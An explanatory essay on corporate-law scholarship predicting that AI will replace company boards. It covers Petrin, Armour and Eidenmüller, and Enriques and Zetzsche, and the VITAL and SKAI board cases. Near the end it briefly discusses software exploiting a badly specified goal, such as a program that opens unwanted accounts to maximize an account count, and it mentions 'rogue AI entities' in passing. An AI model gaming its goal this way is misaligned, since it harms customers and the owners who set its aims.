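# Martin Petrin's prediction of AI-run company boards and how other corporate law scholars see it

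## What did Petrin predict about AI and company boards?

The corporate law scholar Martin Petrin published *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* in the *Columbia Business Law Review* in 2019. He argues that artificial intelligence could take over the running of companies and examines how corporate law would change if it did. He expects the board of directors, the small group of people at the top of almost every large company, to disappear once software can manage companies. He wrote the article as a thought experiment and takes no position on whether the change would be desirable.

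### Shareholders, directors and managers

Loosely speaking, a company belongs to its shareholders, who put in money in return for shares. The shareholders of a large company are usually too many and too scattered to run it, so they elect directors, who meet from time to time as a board. The board appoints managers, led by a chief executive, to run the business from day to day. Kazakhstan's company statute, *On joint stock companies*, is a fair example of how boards and managers divide the work. The board sets the strategy, hires and dismisses the top executives, fixes their pay and approves major transactions, and it may not delegate any of these decisions to the executives.

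INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance* traces boards to medieval merchant guilds and to the age of sail, when investors in the British East India Company wanted some safeguard over ships trading in distant ports. Investors today have much the same worry, because a manager who overpays for a prestigious acquisition or takes things easy is mostly losing other people's money. Economists use the term agency costs for what owners lose because managers may pursue their own interests, including the cost of watching them. Much of modern corporate governance treats the board as the remedy. A monitoring board mainly oversees managers for the shareholders rather than running the business itself, and it usually includes independent directors, who have no other tie to the company or its executives.

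The law also requires directors to act with care and with loyalty to the company, and those who fail may have to pay damages out of their own pocket. But American courts do not expect directors to foresee every risk, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI* explains, and their "business judgment rule" protects most decisions that directors make in good faith and on proper information.

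### From recommending to deciding

Petrin was teaching at University College London when he circulated *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* as a working paper. In his summary of the article, he divides the tasks of directors and managers into administrative work and judgment work. Administrative work is routine and includes scheduling, allocating resources and reporting. Judgment work needs creative, analytical, strategic or interpersonal skill. Directors and managers do both, but judgment makes up much more of the board's work. So whether AI could replace the board depends almost entirely on whether machines can learn to do judgment work. Software that took over all of a company's scheduling and reporting would reduce its middle management but leave its directors largely unaffected.

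Petrin found that everyone in the then-small literature expected AI to take over administrative work completely, but that they disagreed about judgment work. The "skeptics" hold that machines will not be able to replace people at it, which points to a future in which humans and AI lead companies together. The "believers" expect AI to match and then exceed humans at every sort of task. If they are right, AI could replace both directors and managers.

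Petrin sides with the believers because he finds it harder to believe that humans will *always* be superior in some areas than to imagine machines that beat us at everything. This is a good argument against a skeptic who says "never", since a single counterexample would refute a claim about all future technology. It is much weaker against someone who says "not for a long time", or someone who thinks a board needs members whom a court can hold to account, however clever the software is. It also rests on what Petrin finds easier to imagine, rather than on evidence of how software performs in a boardroom.

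In the published article, Petrin adds that AI systems that generate and suggest expert decisions were already common in 2019, and that it is "not an insurmountable step" from there to systems that make the decisions autonomously. For example, a program that advises a fund against buying a certain company is only recommending if the fund's rules require a partner to approve the advice. If the fund drops that requirement, the program makes the decision without any change to its computation, but the shareholders, the existing board, or a legislature must give it that authority. Even if the step takes little engineering, it may be a large one for the owners, because the partner can no longer catch a bad recommendation. Removing that check makes sense only if the program is good enough to go without it.

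Petrin cites AI experts who say that highly advanced machine intelligence could become a reality in 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049 counting from 2019. He adds that the technology may be much closer than people think. The experts' estimate is for the technology, but Petrin gives no date in the summary for the last human board. Nothing he writes there rules out human boards lasting long after the technology arrives.

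### The fused board and fused management

Up to this point, Petrin is making a forecast of his own, that AI will be able to manage companies and that this will happen sooner than we might expect. The rest of his argument assumes that AI already manages companies and asks what corporate law and governance would look like then. A reader can accept the forecast and still think that boards would survive, or find the deductions sound without believing the forecast. People who quote Petrin as predicting the end of the board are combining his forecast with conclusions he drew from an assumption.

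Petrin first deduces that companies will have a fused board, in which a single piece of software combines the various roles and inputs of human directors. He expects AI to replace those directors gradually. Companies now have several directors because members of a group know different things and can catch each other's mistakes. Petrin expects the board of many members to disappear once software can replicate these benefits and make faster and better decisions than humans.

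To meet the condition about groups, a program would need to contain something that serves the purpose of disagreement. Producing one excellent answer very fast would not be enough. Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the Wharton School have built something roughly like this. In their experiment, which Stern describes in *Aye robot your new colleagues might be more firmware than flesh*, six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agendas for a two-hour meeting. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes the AI board as a simulation in which several software agents deliberated over the same business case as the humans, and says that language models can often give better-informed advice than overextended, part-time directors. The design shows that one system can stage a discussion among several points of view, which Petrin's fused board requires.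 However, the agents worked from a prepared case, while directors of a live company have to find out what they have not been told.

Petrin's second deduction, fused management, goes further than the first by merging the board with the managers below it. Companies now have two tiers, one that runs the business and one that oversees it. Petrin suggests that a single "corporate management" body could do the work of both.

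He gives two main reasons. First, he argues that properly programmed management software would drastically reduce agency costs, because it would not have the private interests that make it necessary to monitor human managers. Monitoring, the board's main function, would then become far less important or even obsolete. Second, human directors don't have time to both supervise a company and run it, since most of them have other jobs. Software would not have this limit and could carry out the board's traditional functions along with the daily management.

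Unlimited time would allow one system to do both jobs, but if management software could still serve somebody's private interest, shareholders would want a separate monitor. The case for fused management therefore depends on the claim about agency costs, and that claim depends heavily on the software being "properly programmed". Enriques and Zetzsche, for instance, ask whether the human who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest.

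The first prediction could also come true without the second. A program might replace eight directors and still supervise a human chief executive, which would be a fused board without fused management. Petrin's argument for a fused board requires only software that decides well, while his argument for fused management also requires that nobody has to supervise the software.

Petrin expects that today's liability rules for directors and officers will disappear, give way to suits against the AI entities themselves or, more likely in his view, turn into something like product liability for the software's developers and providers. He also expects AI to need much more specific goals than human managers do and to be able to pursue the interests of several groups at once, so maximizing shareholder wealth may become obsolete as a company's only aim.

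### VITAL: a board member in the press

Petrin warned in 2019 that press stories about AI in management should not always be taken at face value. The best-known such story at the time supports his warning. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm interested in drugs for age-related disease, announced that it had named an algorithm to its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that the program, VITAL, would be the board's sixth member and would vote on whether to invest in a given company, "just like other members of the board". VITAL analyzed large amounts of data on life-science firms and recommended investments.

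VITAL legally had observer status and was never a director. Its practical role was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, reported that the firm, which managed about 100 million euros, wanted a way to enforce data-driven investing in place of intuition and personal contact with founders. Its managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, told Kahn that the algorithm served mostly as a veto: if it spotted red flags, the firm would not invest. This gave VITAL real influence, slightly beyond advice, but only over one type of decision, and the partners could have used the same filter without giving it a place on the board.

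### SKAI: a vote, and a doubtful seat

The second case, at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, is harder to dismiss. The fund is a holding company for the large state enterprises, and the government is its only shareholder. On 2 October 2025 it announced, in *First in the Region* (2025), that a neural network called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. Its developers loaded it with the country's legislation, the fund's governance standards, the minutes of board meetings since 2008, and financial and production figures from the portfolio companies.

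SKAI's vote appears to be general. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that it covers strategic, financial and governance decisions. According to the government's notice, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, the prime minister chaired the first meeting with SKAI on 17 October 2025, and the agenda included the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, told Brkic (2026), in *Inside Samruk Kazyna*, that SKAI had voted on every item. He did not say how it had voted or whether its vote had made any difference.

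Whether SKAI is a director in law is much less clear, and the fund's own documents are inconsistent. The board chapter of its 2025 annual report, *Board of Directors and its Committees*, lists SKAI as "elected as a member" from 26 September 2025 and present at six of the seven meetings held after that. The same chapter includes a photograph and career profile of each human director but not of SKAI. In its sustainability report, under *Board of Directors*, the fund counts SKAI among eight members but not among the four independent ones, although it had announced SKAI as independent. Another chapter of that report, *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, describes SKAI as one would a tool, calling it a platform "used in the work of the Board". When the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange announced a new director in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), it gave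 the size of the board as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

However, the company statute allows only an individual, meaning a human being, to sit on a board, and the fund itself cites that statute as the basis for choosing its directors. Unless a later amendment or the special law on the fund makes an exception, SKAI holds a seat that the general law does not allow. It is safest to say that the fund and its shareholder treat SKAI as a voting member, and that its legal status is doubtful.

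The board decides by simple majority, so when all eight members vote, SKAI can change the result only if the seven people split four to three. Fergana News, an outlet that covers Central Asia, quoted the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko, who pointed out that SKAI has a single vote, that people write its prompts, and that outsiders will never learn the wording. The IT specialists the outlet consulted called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one of them thought a system trained on well-organized data could do useful work.

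SKAI fits the early phase of Petrin's prediction, in which humans and AI work together on boards, and does not yet look like a replacement for human directors. It arrived one day after Kanat Sharlapayev, the president's assistant for economic affairs, left the board, so for a few months an algorithm did take a departed human's place. But SKAI became an extra member after the government elected another presidential official in December 2025 and, in April 2026, gave a seat to Nurlan Baibazarov, who holds Sharlapayev's former post.

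There is also little sign so far that the vote has improved the fund's governance. On 1 December 2026, about fourteen months after SKAI joined, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards of directors and overlapping management positions at Samruk-Kazyna, as the *Astana Times* reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026), and the fund got a new chief executive the same day. It would be unfair to blame SKAI, because the president's complaints predate it and one vote in eight could hardly have resolved them.

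The fund's less publicized use of AI below board level may matter more for Petrin's second prediction. Samruk-Kazyna already uses more than 35 AI agents in finance, procurement, legal support, human resources and other areas, and planned to extend them to its portfolio companies from 2026. It aims for AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. The board and the managers are still separate groups of people, but both have begun to use the same family of software. If fused management ever comes about, it is more likely to start with this shared use of software than with an AI's seat on the board.

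### Advisers without a vote

Most boardroom AI advises directors and has not taken the step Petrin predicted, from recommending decisions to making them. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed an AI system named Aiden Insight to its board in 2024 as an observer without a vote. The system combines a company's own data with external market trends, and its supplier, the technology company G42, promised "real-time insights to inform discussions and guide decisions", according to Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024). A second version, introduced in 2025, runs on the holding company's own infrastructure and adds a live news feed, instant answers about financial indicators and analysis of the whole portfolio. Also in 2025, the Russian firm Komanda.AI introduced an entire virtual board for companies that want strategic advice.

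AI can change a board even if it only gives advice. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) built a theoretical model of a chief executive who can consult AI privately. Human directors in the model both advise and monitor the chief executive, who needs to share information with them to get good advice. The same information helps them monitor. Once AI supplies part of the advice, the chief executive has less reason to share information with the directors. Companies respond by making their boards less independent so that the chief executive will share information again, and monitoring becomes less intense.

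Ferreira and Li's account is a model, not a finding about actual companies, but it describes a way monitoring could weaken that Petrin's summary leaves out. Petrin expects monitoring to fade because software will give owners less to worry about. In Ferreira and Li's model, it weakens while the directors and chief executive are all still human and the chief executive still faces the usual temptations.

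## Do Armour and Eidenmüller expect the same future?

In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller, like Petrin, expect machines to replace the board of directors in the long run. But they think human boards will first have more to do. They also expect the first company without human directors to be a subsidiary with one narrow job, rather than a large company that has gradually replaced its directors with software.

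### More work for human boards

When Armour and Eidenmüller wrote, nearly all commercial AI used supervised machine learning. People label many past examples, such as invoices that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent, and the software learns which features best predict the label and uses them to classify new invoices. Armour and Eidenmüller expected such tools to assist company leaders, not replace them.

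They argue that such tools also give directors something new to oversee, a four-part task they call data governance. A company that wants software to catch fraudulent invoices must first settle which data it may use, since data protection law, confidentiality and copyright set limits, and employees may resent the intrusion. It must then choose a model and decide how to test it. Tuning the model for precision, so that a larger share of the invoices it flags are fraudulent, saves auditors time but may reduce recall, the share of fraudulent invoices it catches. Managers also have to ask whether the model's predictions matter to the company's wider goals. Finally, they have to fit the software into the organization, which can mean retraining employees and changing pay and promotion so that people want to use it.

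Directors can leave most of this work to managers but must oversee it themselves. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, require every board to have some way of checking that the company obeys the law. Armour and Eidenmüller think this duty will come to include data governance. Boards would then need members who understand the technology, and perhaps a separate committee for it. In 2013 only 3% of American public companies had a technology committee.

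Petrin (2024), in *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, describes the same period differently. He expects boards to shrink as AI takes over more of their tasks, until a single system does everything. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because a smaller board could still have more to oversee. But Petrin estimates that AI can take over only about 20% of a board's tasks as long as it is limited to administrative work, compared with more than half of what managers do. That would save directors little time, and they could easily use it up checking the software. Until AI can do judgment work, Armour and Eidenmüller's busier board seems the better guess.

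### The self-driving subsidiary

Armour and Eidenmüller call a company a self-driving corporation if AI makes its top decisions without human directors. They expect the first ones to be self-driving subsidiaries, each owned by a parent company and limited to a narrow function. Large groups already set up many subsidiaries for a single purpose. One of the article's examples is the special purpose vehicle, which might only hold a pool of loans and pass the borrowers' payments on to investors.

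Managing a whole conglomerate may well require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Armour and Eidenmüller define as AI as good as a human in every dimension of intelligence, but managing the pool of loans does not. Software that is very bad at negotiating with a trade union could still be worth putting in charge if the company's decisions depend on something it does better than people, such as spotting signs of trouble in thousands of accounts. A company can therefore wait for the software to improve or narrow the job. Armour and Eidenmüller thought that little more than the technology of 2020 might be enough for very limited functions.

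A self-driving subsidiary is a much smaller change than Petrin's fused board, though, because the parent still has human directors, who chose the subsidiary's purpose and can close it. It is more like automating a department than abolishing the board.

### "Substituted by machines"

Armour and Eidenmüller expect independent companies to follow. They argue that if algorithms perform better than human directors, keeping the humans would be inefficient, and competition will eventually force businesses to operate without them. They reject the idea that companies would hire professional firms to serve as their boards, because they expect the board to be "substituted by machines". Petrin reaches the same conclusion. Armour and Eidenmüller's prediction depends on algorithms being better than human directors and on company law allowing algorithms to take over.

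Petrin bases his prediction mostly on what the software will be able to do, whereas Armour and Eidenmüller add that competition would make companies use it. That pressure may be weak when it comes to boards. A board is a small part of a large company's costs, its biggest decisions can take years to prove right or wrong, and plenty of companies with mediocre boards survive for decades. Competition would put even less pressure on a state-owned fund like Samruk-Kazyna.

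Petrin is mainly interested in what happens inside the company, to its boards, managers and shareholders, but also mentions the danger of "rogue AI entities". Armour and Eidenmüller are more concerned with outsiders whom a self-driving corporation might harm. They expect company law to focus less on helping investors and managers work together and more on protecting the public. A rule that every company must have human directors would then serve much the same purpose as a safety regulation.

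### Too few examples to learn from

Armour and Eidenmüller doubted that the AI of 2020 could run a company because supervised learning needs many examples that resemble the cases the software will handle. Developers often trained their products on the emails of Enron, an American energy company, because a regulator had made them public. By 2020 these emails were almost twenty years old and full of the American business idiom of their day, which limited their use for companies in other countries or later years.

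Strategy is harder for AI. Armour and Eidenmüller concluded that most questions at the top of a company come up too rarely, and depend too much on the particular company, for software to learn the answers. A company may make thousands of decisions about following up sales leads but only one about buying its largest rival. They thought AI could still help with scenario planning, where general data about the economy or political unrest are useful. But their objection covered a central part of a director's job, since directors in a McKinsey survey that Petrin cites spent 27% of their time on strategy, more than on anything else.

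This account of AI was reasonable in 2020 but is now out of date. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of general text, so a user can give one the papers for a single decision without first collecting hundreds of similar decisions. Petrin's 2024 article describes an early example, in which two strategy experts asked ChatGPT for disruptive business ideas for a large European transport company. Its suggestions came close to those that human executives had produced in a workshop, but the experts still concluded that AI would not replace human strategists.

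The INSEAD and Wharton experiment is a more direct test. Its results appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2025 under the title *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. The AI board followed normal board procedure, and its agents shared a structured memory. Independent experts and AI assessors judged it and the six human boards under eight headings:

- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were to implement
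- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- performance of the chair

Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot* that the AI board did better in almost every way. According to the assessors, the humans kept discussing their options without choosing a clear strategy, made limited use of the papers they were given and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and included next steps in its decisions. Its weakness was the informal, interpersonal and cultural side of governance.

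Armour and Eidenmüller's reasoning implies that the AI board should have struggled with a one-off strategic case, but it didn't. A lack of earlier examples is no longer a good reason to think that AI cannot produce a sensible strategy. But software is also hard to check when decisions are rare, and better models don't change that. A company can measure the software's precision and recall over a thousand invoices, but after one acquisition it can hardly tell whether the software's choice was sound or lucky.

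The experiment does not help with this problem, because nobody carried out the boards' decisions. The assessors could judge how well each board argued and planned, but a board can quote every figure in its papers and still choose the wrong strategy. The experiment also tested only one AI board on one case, so an AI board might not win by as much in other tests. AI assessors may favor work that resembles their own, though the human experts agreed with them on decision quality.

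Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a Cambridge experiment with a simulated car industry, in which AI beat human participants on profitability and market share but handled unpredictable events badly. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, adds that real executives face changing problems that nobody has defined for them, often with missing or inaccurate data.

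The INSEAD and Wharton researchers concluded that AI boards won't replace humans but are already useful for rehearsing discussions, testing options and finding blind spots. One of them, Valery Yakubovich, told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would avoid major mistakes, and that one mistake can escalate very fast. This is a good reason for caution today but weaker evidence about the future, because human boards make major mistakes too and the AI in the experiment is already more than a year old.

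### Two old timelines and a new forecast

The difference in timing is smaller than it looks. The experts Petrin cited gave dates between 2039 and 2049. Armour and Eidenmüller cited a 2018 survey of leading AI scientists, whose estimates for AGI ranged from a decade to two centuries, or from 2028 to 2218. Petrin's dates fall inside that range. Armour and Eidenmüller were less certain than Petrin, but they did not necessarily expect a later date. They also thought some companies could do without human directors before AGI arrived.

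Both timelines now look long. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI could automate all white-collar work, presumably including a company director's. This is a more demanding standard than Armour and Eidenmüller's definition of AGI, and the date is more than a decade before Petrin's earliest one.

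Their main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors. Their forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. A forecast that moved this far in three months could move back, but it would have to be wrong by more than ten years for Petrin's dates to look too early.

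A short timeline would also change the case for starting with subsidiaries. Armour and Eidenmüller expected a period in which AI could run a narrow business but not a broad one. If general AI arrives within a few years, this period may be brief, and the software might be ready for the parent company almost as soon as for the subsidiary. Companies could still have good reason to start with a subsidiary, because a mistake there would usually do less damage. The law would matter more, because legislatures are unlikely to rewrite the rules on directors as quickly as the technology improves.

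### What should an AI manager aim for?

Armour and Eidenmüller agree with Petrin that software needs more exact goals than human directors do, but he and they draw different conclusions about what companies will aim for. Petrin thinks shareholder wealth may not remain the only goal, because he expects AI to cope well with complexity and to balance several aims within limits such as strict obedience to the law.

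Armour and Eidenmüller point out that a single financial target is much easier to specify than a broad goal. German law, for example, tells the management board of a stock corporation to act in the "best interests of the company". Human directors can work with this vague phrase. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that somebody would have to tell an algorithm how much the share price matters, over what period, and what to do when goals conflict.

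Armour and Eidenmüller also warn of "dashboard myopia", a tendency to focus on what is easy to measure, such as share prices, turnover and short-term risks. Harm to outsiders, ethical questions and long-term risks then get too little attention. This is already a problem for companies run only for shareholders, and they expect it to be worse for companies with several goals.

Suppose a company is thinking of closing a plant with 400 workers. Closure would cost €30 million in redundancy payments and save €8 million a year. Even an AI manager with orders to maximize profit can't decide until somebody chooses the period over which to measure it. Leaving interest aside, closure loses €6 million over three years but gains €10 million over five.

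If the company also wants to consider the workers, someone has to decide how much a lost job counts. Over five years, closure is worthwhile only if the company values each job at less than €25,000. The company could instead set a limit, such as no closure unless most of the workers are offered another job. It would also have to decide whether to count the harm to the town and to local suppliers, because any harm it leaves out does not affect the result.

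Once the AI manager has these instructions, it could compare hundreds of alternatives, including partial closures and new uses for the site. Petrin is right that software might do this far better than a board with little time. But computing can't determine whether a job should count for €20,000 or €30,000. Bruner (2020) argues more generally, in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, that people have choices about how to develop and use these technologies, and must base them on an idea of corporate purpose "external to the technology itself". On this view, AI does nothing to settle the old argument about what companies are for.

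Being able to balance many interests also doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. Petrin suggests in his 2024 article that shareholders might still select the AI system and switch to another with different business preferences. Shareholders with this power could choose software that gives little weight to other people's jobs. If shareholder wealth does become obsolete as the sole goal, it will probably be because legislators or shareholders wanted the change, which better software would only make easier.

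Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, doubts that replacing human directors would be so radical. She argues that since the seventeenth century boards have served the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves, and asks whether AI under the same constraints would make much difference. It could in the case of the plant, which human directors can close or keep open without ever stating what they think a job is worth. A written goal would put a figure on record that workers, shareholders and politicians could all argue about. The argument would be sharper if the company wanted to replace the workers with AI. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, says that employees' interests need more attention in that situation.

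A company that tries to avoid the argument by letting software infer the goal from past decisions may also teach it the managers' mistakes. Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner (2025), in *AI in Corporate Governance*, tried this with a large set of companies' investment and financing decisions. Along with the managers' aims, the software learned errors such as underestimating the true cost of capital. An AI manager with this bias would probably keep too much money tied up in old plants, and the company might mistake that for concern about the workers.

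Language models offer another way around the problem, one that neither Petrin in 2019 nor Armour and Eidenmüller in 2020 discussed. A company can tell a model to act in the company's "best interests", without giving it a formula, and still get a recommendation about the plant. But the model must still weigh the jobs against the savings, and its training will affect how it does so. Petrin notes that most companies rent their AI from outside providers and have little or no control over the algorithms. The company could therefore close the plant, or keep it open, based on a trade-off that none of its shareholders or directors chose.

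## Would software on the board end conflicts of interest?

Petrin bases his case for merging the board with the managers on the claim that properly programmed software would have no private interests and would therefore drastically cut agency costs. He even suggests that AI could solve the agency problem between shareholders and managers. He expects scholars of corporate governance to turn instead to standards for designing and controlling algorithms and holding them to account.

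The law professors Luca Enriques, of Oxford, and Dirk Zetzsche, of the University of Luxembourg, think that conflicts of interest will persist even with software on the board. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), they argue that people with interests of their own will still choose and control the software.

### Perfect machines and imperfect directors

Enriques and Zetzsche use the term CorpTech for AI, data analytics, distributed ledgers and smart contracts used in corporate governance. A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single administrator can secretly alter it. A smart contract is a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. CorpTech includes software for setting executives' pay, managing risk and checking that the company obeys the law, but not software for ordinary operations such as sales or production.

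The tech nirvana fallacy is the error of comparing supposedly perfect machines with failure-prone humans. Enriques and Zetzsche trace the idea to the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticized a "nirvana approach" that judges the real world against an ideal one. Demsetz thought people who reason this way tend to assume that the alternatives are better, that improvements are free and that people could be different from how they are. Imagining a program with none of the failings of human directors is the same error, because people write any program a company can buy, and other people decide to pay for it.

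Enriques and Zetzsche mainly criticize scholars they call "tech proponents". One is David Yermack of New York University, who expects companies to post their ordinary transactions on a public ledger, so that anyone could draw up a company's accounts at any time. Assaf Hamdani and three co-authors suggest that AI may become better on average than people at governance decisions, because it processes information better and has no biases or side interests, but they would still have the board choose the algorithms and advise on strategy. Enriques and Zetzsche cite Petrin in footnotes, for predicting AI directors and for the view that technology is unbiased. Although they were not replying to him, his argument for fused management is weaker too if they are right about who controls the software.

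Enriques and Zetzsche argue that software that learns from the past may repeat old biases or produce new ones that nobody intended. They cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of a Facebook advertising algorithm that was meant to be gender-neutral but showed advertisements for science and engineering courses to more men than women, because reaching women cost more. They also argue that ethical norms are too vague to teach to a machine, and that a program built on yes-or-no rules cannot decide how to respond to an employee's wrongdoing, because no two cases are quite alike.

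The last two objections are weaker now than when they were made. A language model can read the file on a disciplinary case and weigh the circumstances without a yes-or-no rule, though it may still weigh them wrongly. The advertising example remains more convincing, because the algorithm did what its designers asked and the goal itself caused the problem. But the strongest part of Enriques and Zetzsche's argument does not depend on how capable the software is.

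### Wells Fargo's 3.5 million accounts

Enriques and Zetzsche open their article with the American bank Wells Fargo, which admitted opening about 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without its customers' knowledge. The fake accounts inflated the bank's earnings and its share price. By the time the article appeared, the scandal had cost more than $4.5 billion, regulators had capped the bank's assets, and three chief executives had left within three years.

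Monitoring software seems well suited to detecting this kind of fraud. With the right records, a program might have flagged thousands of new accounts that nobody used, or branches where customers seemed to open far more accounts than anywhere else. The fraud began in the retail sales department, and Enriques and Zetzsche point out that the warning signs were available only at that level. The board's quarterly reports would have shown a bank that was doing well, so a program that used only those reports would have missed the signs.

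The software would therefore have had to connect to the bank's sales systems, which managers run. In most companies the head of information technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Executives who benefited from the inflated results could have chosen the program, decided which records it read and set how suspicious an account had to look before anyone received an alert. They would not have needed to sabotage it, because raising that threshold to spare the auditors false alarms would have seemed like good management and might have left most of the fake accounts unnoticed.

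Even so, monitoring software might well have caught the fraud early if independent directors had controlled it. But the bank would have needed those directors, or somebody like them, to keep the executives from controlling it.

Enriques and Zetzsche also think the case shows that politically charged work needs humans. The bank had to face about a dozen congressional hearings and try to repair its reputation. This argument is less convincing as a defense of the board, because a company run by software could hire a person to speak to Congress without making that person a director.

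### Who buys the software?

Enriques and Zetzsche focus on whether the human who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest. If so, the technology will serve that person's interests. They write in *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agency problems "cannot be coded away".

Suppliers of executive pay software, for example, know who signs the contract and will design a product that this buyer likes. One program might compare a chief executive's pay with what chief executives earn at every company of similar size, and another only with what they earn at the most successful ones. Both could be free of errors, but a chief executive with any say in the purchase would probably prefer the second. Enriques and Zetzsche expect such software to produce a package that is "perfect" only for the people who control the process.

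Software may also make directors less suspicious. Directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company, and good directors learn to doubt what the chief executive chooses to show them. Enriques and Zetzsche warn that directors may find it harder to question figures from a supposedly objective machine, and could become the executives' puppets without suspecting it.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition between suppliers would solve the problem by letting one of them build a reputation for protecting shareholders. A few firms tend to dominate software markets, and governance software usually has to be tailored to the company with the managers' help, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust. Suppliers also have to please whoever buys the software, and if that person already put the shareholders first, the company would not need software to solve the conflict.

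Yermack's public ledger would bypass the board by letting shareholders monitor managers directly. But companies have good reasons for secrecy. Apple refused for years to publish sales figures for its watch because they would have been very useful to competitors as well as investors. Many shareholders also have little reason to monitor managers. An index fund that pays to work out how to vote may raise the value of a company's shares, but rival funds that own the same shares gain as much without paying anything.

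Activist investors, who buy shares in order to press for changes, have more reason to get involved. Enriques and Zetzsche describe their decision with a simple inequality. Activism pays if

R − (I + T + E) > 0,

where R is the return from a campaign, I the cost of information, T the cost of trading and E the cost of engaging with the company. Suppose a campaign returns $10 million and costs $4 million for information, $2 million for trading and $3 million for engagement, which leaves a profit of $1 million. New technology might make markets better informed and cut the return to $8 million. If it also halved the costs of information and trading, the profit would rise to $2 million. There could then be more activists with competing demands, and more work for a board that mediates between them and the managers.

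### Does this refute Petrin?

Enriques and Zetzsche limit their claim to the predictable future. They accept that software would only have to be better than human directors, not perfect, to justify an algorithmic board, and that in the distant future it might keep managers under control better than people can. They also concede that if humans hand control of companies to machines, this may solve the core problems of corporate governance, but they add that people will by then have "more pressing issues to worry about".

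Enriques and Zetzsche describe companies in which human managers influence the software that is supposed to watch them, but Petrin assumes a fully automated company with no human managers. The Wells Fargo executives would not be there to raise the threshold. The critique is therefore a good argument against putting an AI system on the board of an ordinary company and no longer worrying about its executives, but it does not refute Petrin's prediction about companies run entirely by AI.

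Petrin still has a problem because somebody has to choose the software, set its goals, approve updates and decide when to replace it, and the conflict of interest could move to that person. Suppose a shareholder with 60% of a company instructs its AI manager to buy parts for €10 million more than they are worth from another firm, which the shareholder wholly owns. The shareholder loses €6 million through the first company and gains €10 million through the second, while the other shareholders lose €4 million. An AI manager that follows its instructions would make this purchase every year if told to, whereas a human director might hesitate for fear of being sued.

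In a company without a dominant shareholder, thousands of investors would have to choose the software together. Index funds would still have only a weak incentive to study the options. The investors might leave the choice to the supplier, which could design the software to favor its own products, or they might elect a few people to choose for them, a group much like a board.

Software could also cause harm without serving anyone's private interest. Enriques and Zetzsche cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who compare an incomplete contract with a badly specified goal for a robot. A program can exploit a gap in its goal much as a manager may exploit a gap in a contract to get rich, even though the program has nothing to gain. Wells Fargo staff opened accounts that nobody wanted while under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. A program designed to maximize the number of accounts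 might have done the same.

Petrin claims that agency costs would fall drastically, which could be true even if some remained. This is plausible for a company that AI runs entirely. Human managers can favor themselves in thousands of decisions a year, and replacing these managers would leave people with only the relatively few decisions about the software and its goals. Fewer decisions are easier to monitor, but each would matter far more, because a bias in the goal would affect everything the company did. The company would still need a monitor, though less than it does now. Petrin comes close to accepting this when he predicts that standards for controlling algorithms will become central.

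Armour and Eidenmüller expect today's AI to reduce many of the familiar agency costs inside companies but to make oversight at the top harder, and they suggest that agency costs may "just change shape". Theirs seems the best description of the three, because it allows for both the savings Petrin expects and the new conflicts over the software that worry Enriques and Zetzsche.

### Committees and disclosure

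Enriques and Zetzsche propose remedies they call rather traditional. First, boards would oversee CorpTech through a technology committee or an existing committee with the right expertise. Technology committees were already becoming more common when the two scholars wrote, but they mostly dealt with cyberattacks and other operational risks. Enriques and Zetzsche want them to look for conflicts of interest as well. The committee would monitor contract negotiations with the programmers, review the design settings of crucial algorithms and perhaps have a say in what the company's own programmers earn.

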